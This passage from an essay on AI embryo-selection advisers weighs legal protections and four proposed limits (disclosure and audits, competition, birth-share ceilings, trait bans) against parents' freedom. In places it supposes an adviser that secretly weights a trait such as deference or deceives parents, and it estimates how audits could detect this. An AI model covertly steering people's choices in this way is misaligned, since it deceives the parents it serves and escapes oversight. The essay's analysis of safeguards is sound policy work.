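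Rival advisers would restore some of the protection. Suppose *N* advisers have equal market shares, and their biases on a trait have the same typical size but could point in either direction. If the biases are unrelated, they partly cancel, and their typical net effect is 1/√*N* of what a single adviser serving everyone would have. If each pair of biases has correlation *r*, the fraction is √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*).

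| Advisers | Net effect if biases are unrelated | Net effect if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 79% |
| 10 | 32% | 74% |
| 100 | 10% | 71% |

If the companies' biases had a correlation of 0.5, 71% of the effect would remain even with a hundred companies. Companies that build on the same underlying AI model, or train on the same satisfaction ratings, could easily have correlated biases. The number of brands is therefore a poor measure of how independent the advice is.

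### The EU Charter and the Genocide Convention

Article 3 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, on the integrity of the person, prohibits "eugenic practices, in particular those aiming at the selection of persons" in medicine and biology. The Charter has been legally binding since 2009. According to its official explanations, the prohibition concerns organised selection programmes, such as sterilisation campaigns, forced pregnancy and compulsory marriage within an ethnic group. Its literal wording is broader and might cover every embryo test.

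The Charter would therefore cover a law like Japan's, and perhaps cash grants for sterilisation like Singapore's, if an EU member state adopted such a measure. It has not stopped Denmark or Cyprus from offering prenatal tests. It binds EU institutions, and member states only when they apply EU law, so it gives little direct protection against a private company. An adviser falls outside the practices that the explanations describe if its customers come freely and its owners have no plan for the population.

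The EU's AI Act, whose first bans took effect in February 2025, does apply to companies. It prohibits AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm. This ban might cover an adviser that deceived parents, but probably not one that disclosed its preference. Even with a deceptive adviser, a regulator would have to identify the harm, which would be difficult if the child were healthy and only slightly more deferential than another child would have been.

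The Genocide Convention of 1948 protects groups rather than individuals. Article II(d) lists "imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group" among the acts that count as genocide when committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. In its 1998 judgment against Jean-Paul Akayesu, the international tribunal for Rwanda said that such measures could be mental as well as physical, and could include sterilisation, forced birth control, separating the sexes and banning marriages. In 2021 an unofficial tribunal in London, chaired by the barrister Geoffrey Nice, relied on this clause when it concluded that China had committed genocide against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. China denies committing genocide.

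Unlike the Charter, the Convention applies to private individuals as well as governments. An executive who secretly had an adviser discourage one ethnic group from having children, in order to destroy that group, might be guilty under it, although a court would have to decide whether hidden persuasion counts as "imposing" a measure. The Convention does not list disabled people among the groups it protects, so the clause would not have covered Germany's sterilisation of people with schizophrenia or Japan's sterilisation of deaf people. The clause also requires an intent to destroy a group, so it does not cover Sparrow's example of a minority that disappears because its own members choose fairer children, or an adviser that makes every group more deferential.

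Both texts were responses to governments that had a plan and used force. Broadening the word "eugenic" would not help much, because people who agree that a practice is dangerous may still disagree about whether it is eugenics. A rule about the adviser would be easier to apply.

### Four limits on the adviser

The first limit is disclosure. A company would publish every trait its system scores and the weight it gives each one, and an outside auditor would check this list against the company's records. The audit is feasible. If an adviser choosing among five embryos secretly gave deference a weight of 0.3, the chosen embryos would score about 0.35 standard deviations (SD) higher on deference than the declared ranking would predict. An auditor testing a thousand traits at once would need records from about 200 couples to have a good chance of detecting this, or about 1,800 if the hidden weight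 were 0.1. The audit can find only traits for which a genetic score exists, but an adviser can't rank embryos by a trait it has no means of detecting.

Parents may leave a disclosed default alone, as the thought experiment suggested, so a disclosure rule would also need to make the company set the weight of every trait to zero until the parents chose otherwise. *genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, similarly proposes that clinics offer traits one by one, because if parents can buy only a single "health index", whoever built the index has in effect made their choices. He argues more broadly that "no one" should decide which traits are good for everybody, and that parents should decide for their own child. He compares eugenics to a ministry that makes people say only good things. Some statements are better than others, but that does not justify letting one body impose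 them.

Offering traits separately helps, but couples will still need advice. MeteoWeb counts 35 models in Nucleus's set, and a couple who received a score from each one for five embryos would face 175 figures. Most couples would want someone or something to combine them.

The second limit is competition. Benson-Tilsen warns that if a few people owned most providers, a bad actor could control genetic choices across a whole population. He suggests antitrust rules, open research and technology licensing so that new providers can enter the market. For competition to give full protection, regulators would also have to check whether rival providers rely on the same AI model or training data.

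A third limit would be a ceiling on the share of births that any one system advises. The ceiling should be lower for stronger selection methods. If society would tolerate a shift of at most 0.01 SD per generation from one adviser, the gains assumed in the thought experiment would let that adviser advise on about 29% of births with today's weak scores, 7% with ten embryos and a strong score, and 1.7% with iterated embryo selection. A ceiling limits the damage from one company's error but not from a bias that all the companies share, so the auditor would also have to pool all their records.

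Pooling records of parents' choices would conflict with Benson-Tilsen's wish to keep those choices private, possibly by law. An auditor could use anonymous records, as cancer registries do, though genetic data is hard to anonymize. Benson-Tilsen also wants society to keep listening to the children born from these choices and to change course if necessary. That is sensible for most traits but unreliable for deference, because children selected to complain little would be less likely to report problems.

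The last limit is a public decision about which traits companies may score. Britain's regulator already licenses embryo tests condition by condition. Such a decision could stop a height race, which neither disclosure nor competition would prevent. Benson-Tilsen distrusts state involvement because he thinks disinterested parties should not impose reproductive choices on people, and he considers the state among the most disinterested. But banning a few traits differs from imposing a favoured type, and he accepts that some bans may be necessary. He also suggests letting communities such as the Deaf community decide on choices about their own trait.

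A reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay pointed out that its commitments seem to leave only appeals to parents' conscience as a way to stop a race for tall sons. The state may not intervene, counsellors should not steer, neighbours should not apply pressure and choices should be private. Benson-Tilsen admitted that his answers did not satisfy him. He tentatively preferred strong professional norms, under which most clinics would refuse to push height very high but a determined couple could still find one that would. He also floated a referendum in which a ban would need about 95% support. Professional norms would slow a race if most clinics kept to them, but American companies already sell intelligence scores against the advice of the ASRM, the main body of fertility doctors.

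### What parents lose

An objection to these limits is that they restrict parents' freedom in one of the most private decisions of their lives. The objection is serious because the worst abuses in the history of eugenics came from governments that claimed to be protecting the population.

Some of the limits hardly restrict parents. Disclosure and audit requirements fall on the company, and a couple who want a deferential child may still choose one. But a ban on scoring a trait removes one of their options, and a ceiling may prevent a couple from using the adviser they prefer.

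Gyngell and Douglas doubt that parents have an unlimited right to determine their children's genes. Even if people own themselves, they do not own their children, who are separate people. Parents have wide freedom in raising a child, but the state requires schooling and intervenes against neglect. An analogy with upbringing therefore supports at most a limited right to determine a child's genes.

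The British philosopher John Harris would allow restrictions only where the harms are "real and present, not future and speculative". Otherwise, he warns, imaginative tyrants could invent possible harms to justify any restriction. Gyngell and Douglas reply that a harm need not be certain or immediate, since a state may stop parents from giving a child a poison that kills one time in a hundred or takes years to work. It also doesn't matter that no single couple makes a noticeable difference. Few people object to a law against burning household rubbish, even though one household's fire does little damage.

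Another objection, based on the non-identity problem, is that if the damage takes centuries to appear, the people it affects will owe their existence to the choices that caused it. Gyngell and Douglas answer with Parfit's example of a risky policy that makes life slightly better for a century but causes a catastrophe after three centuries. Most people think a government may reject that policy, even though rejecting it makes some people in the next century worse off and saves nobody who would otherwise have been a victim. The answer relies on this intuition, but giving it up would also undermine much of the case for preventing climate change in the distant future.

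Harris's warning still matters when deciding how much to restrict, and when. Gyngell and Douglas concede that we may never have strong enough evidence about a particular trait to justify intervening. Selection for deference is currently only a thought experiment, and IVF accounts for fewer than 3% of American births, so it would be hard to justify turning couples away from an adviser now. Keeping auditable records is much easier to defend, because it places little burden on parents and nobody could reconstruct missing records later. A ceiling could wait until a system approached it, and a couple excluded by the ceiling could still use a rival system or choose an embryo themselves.
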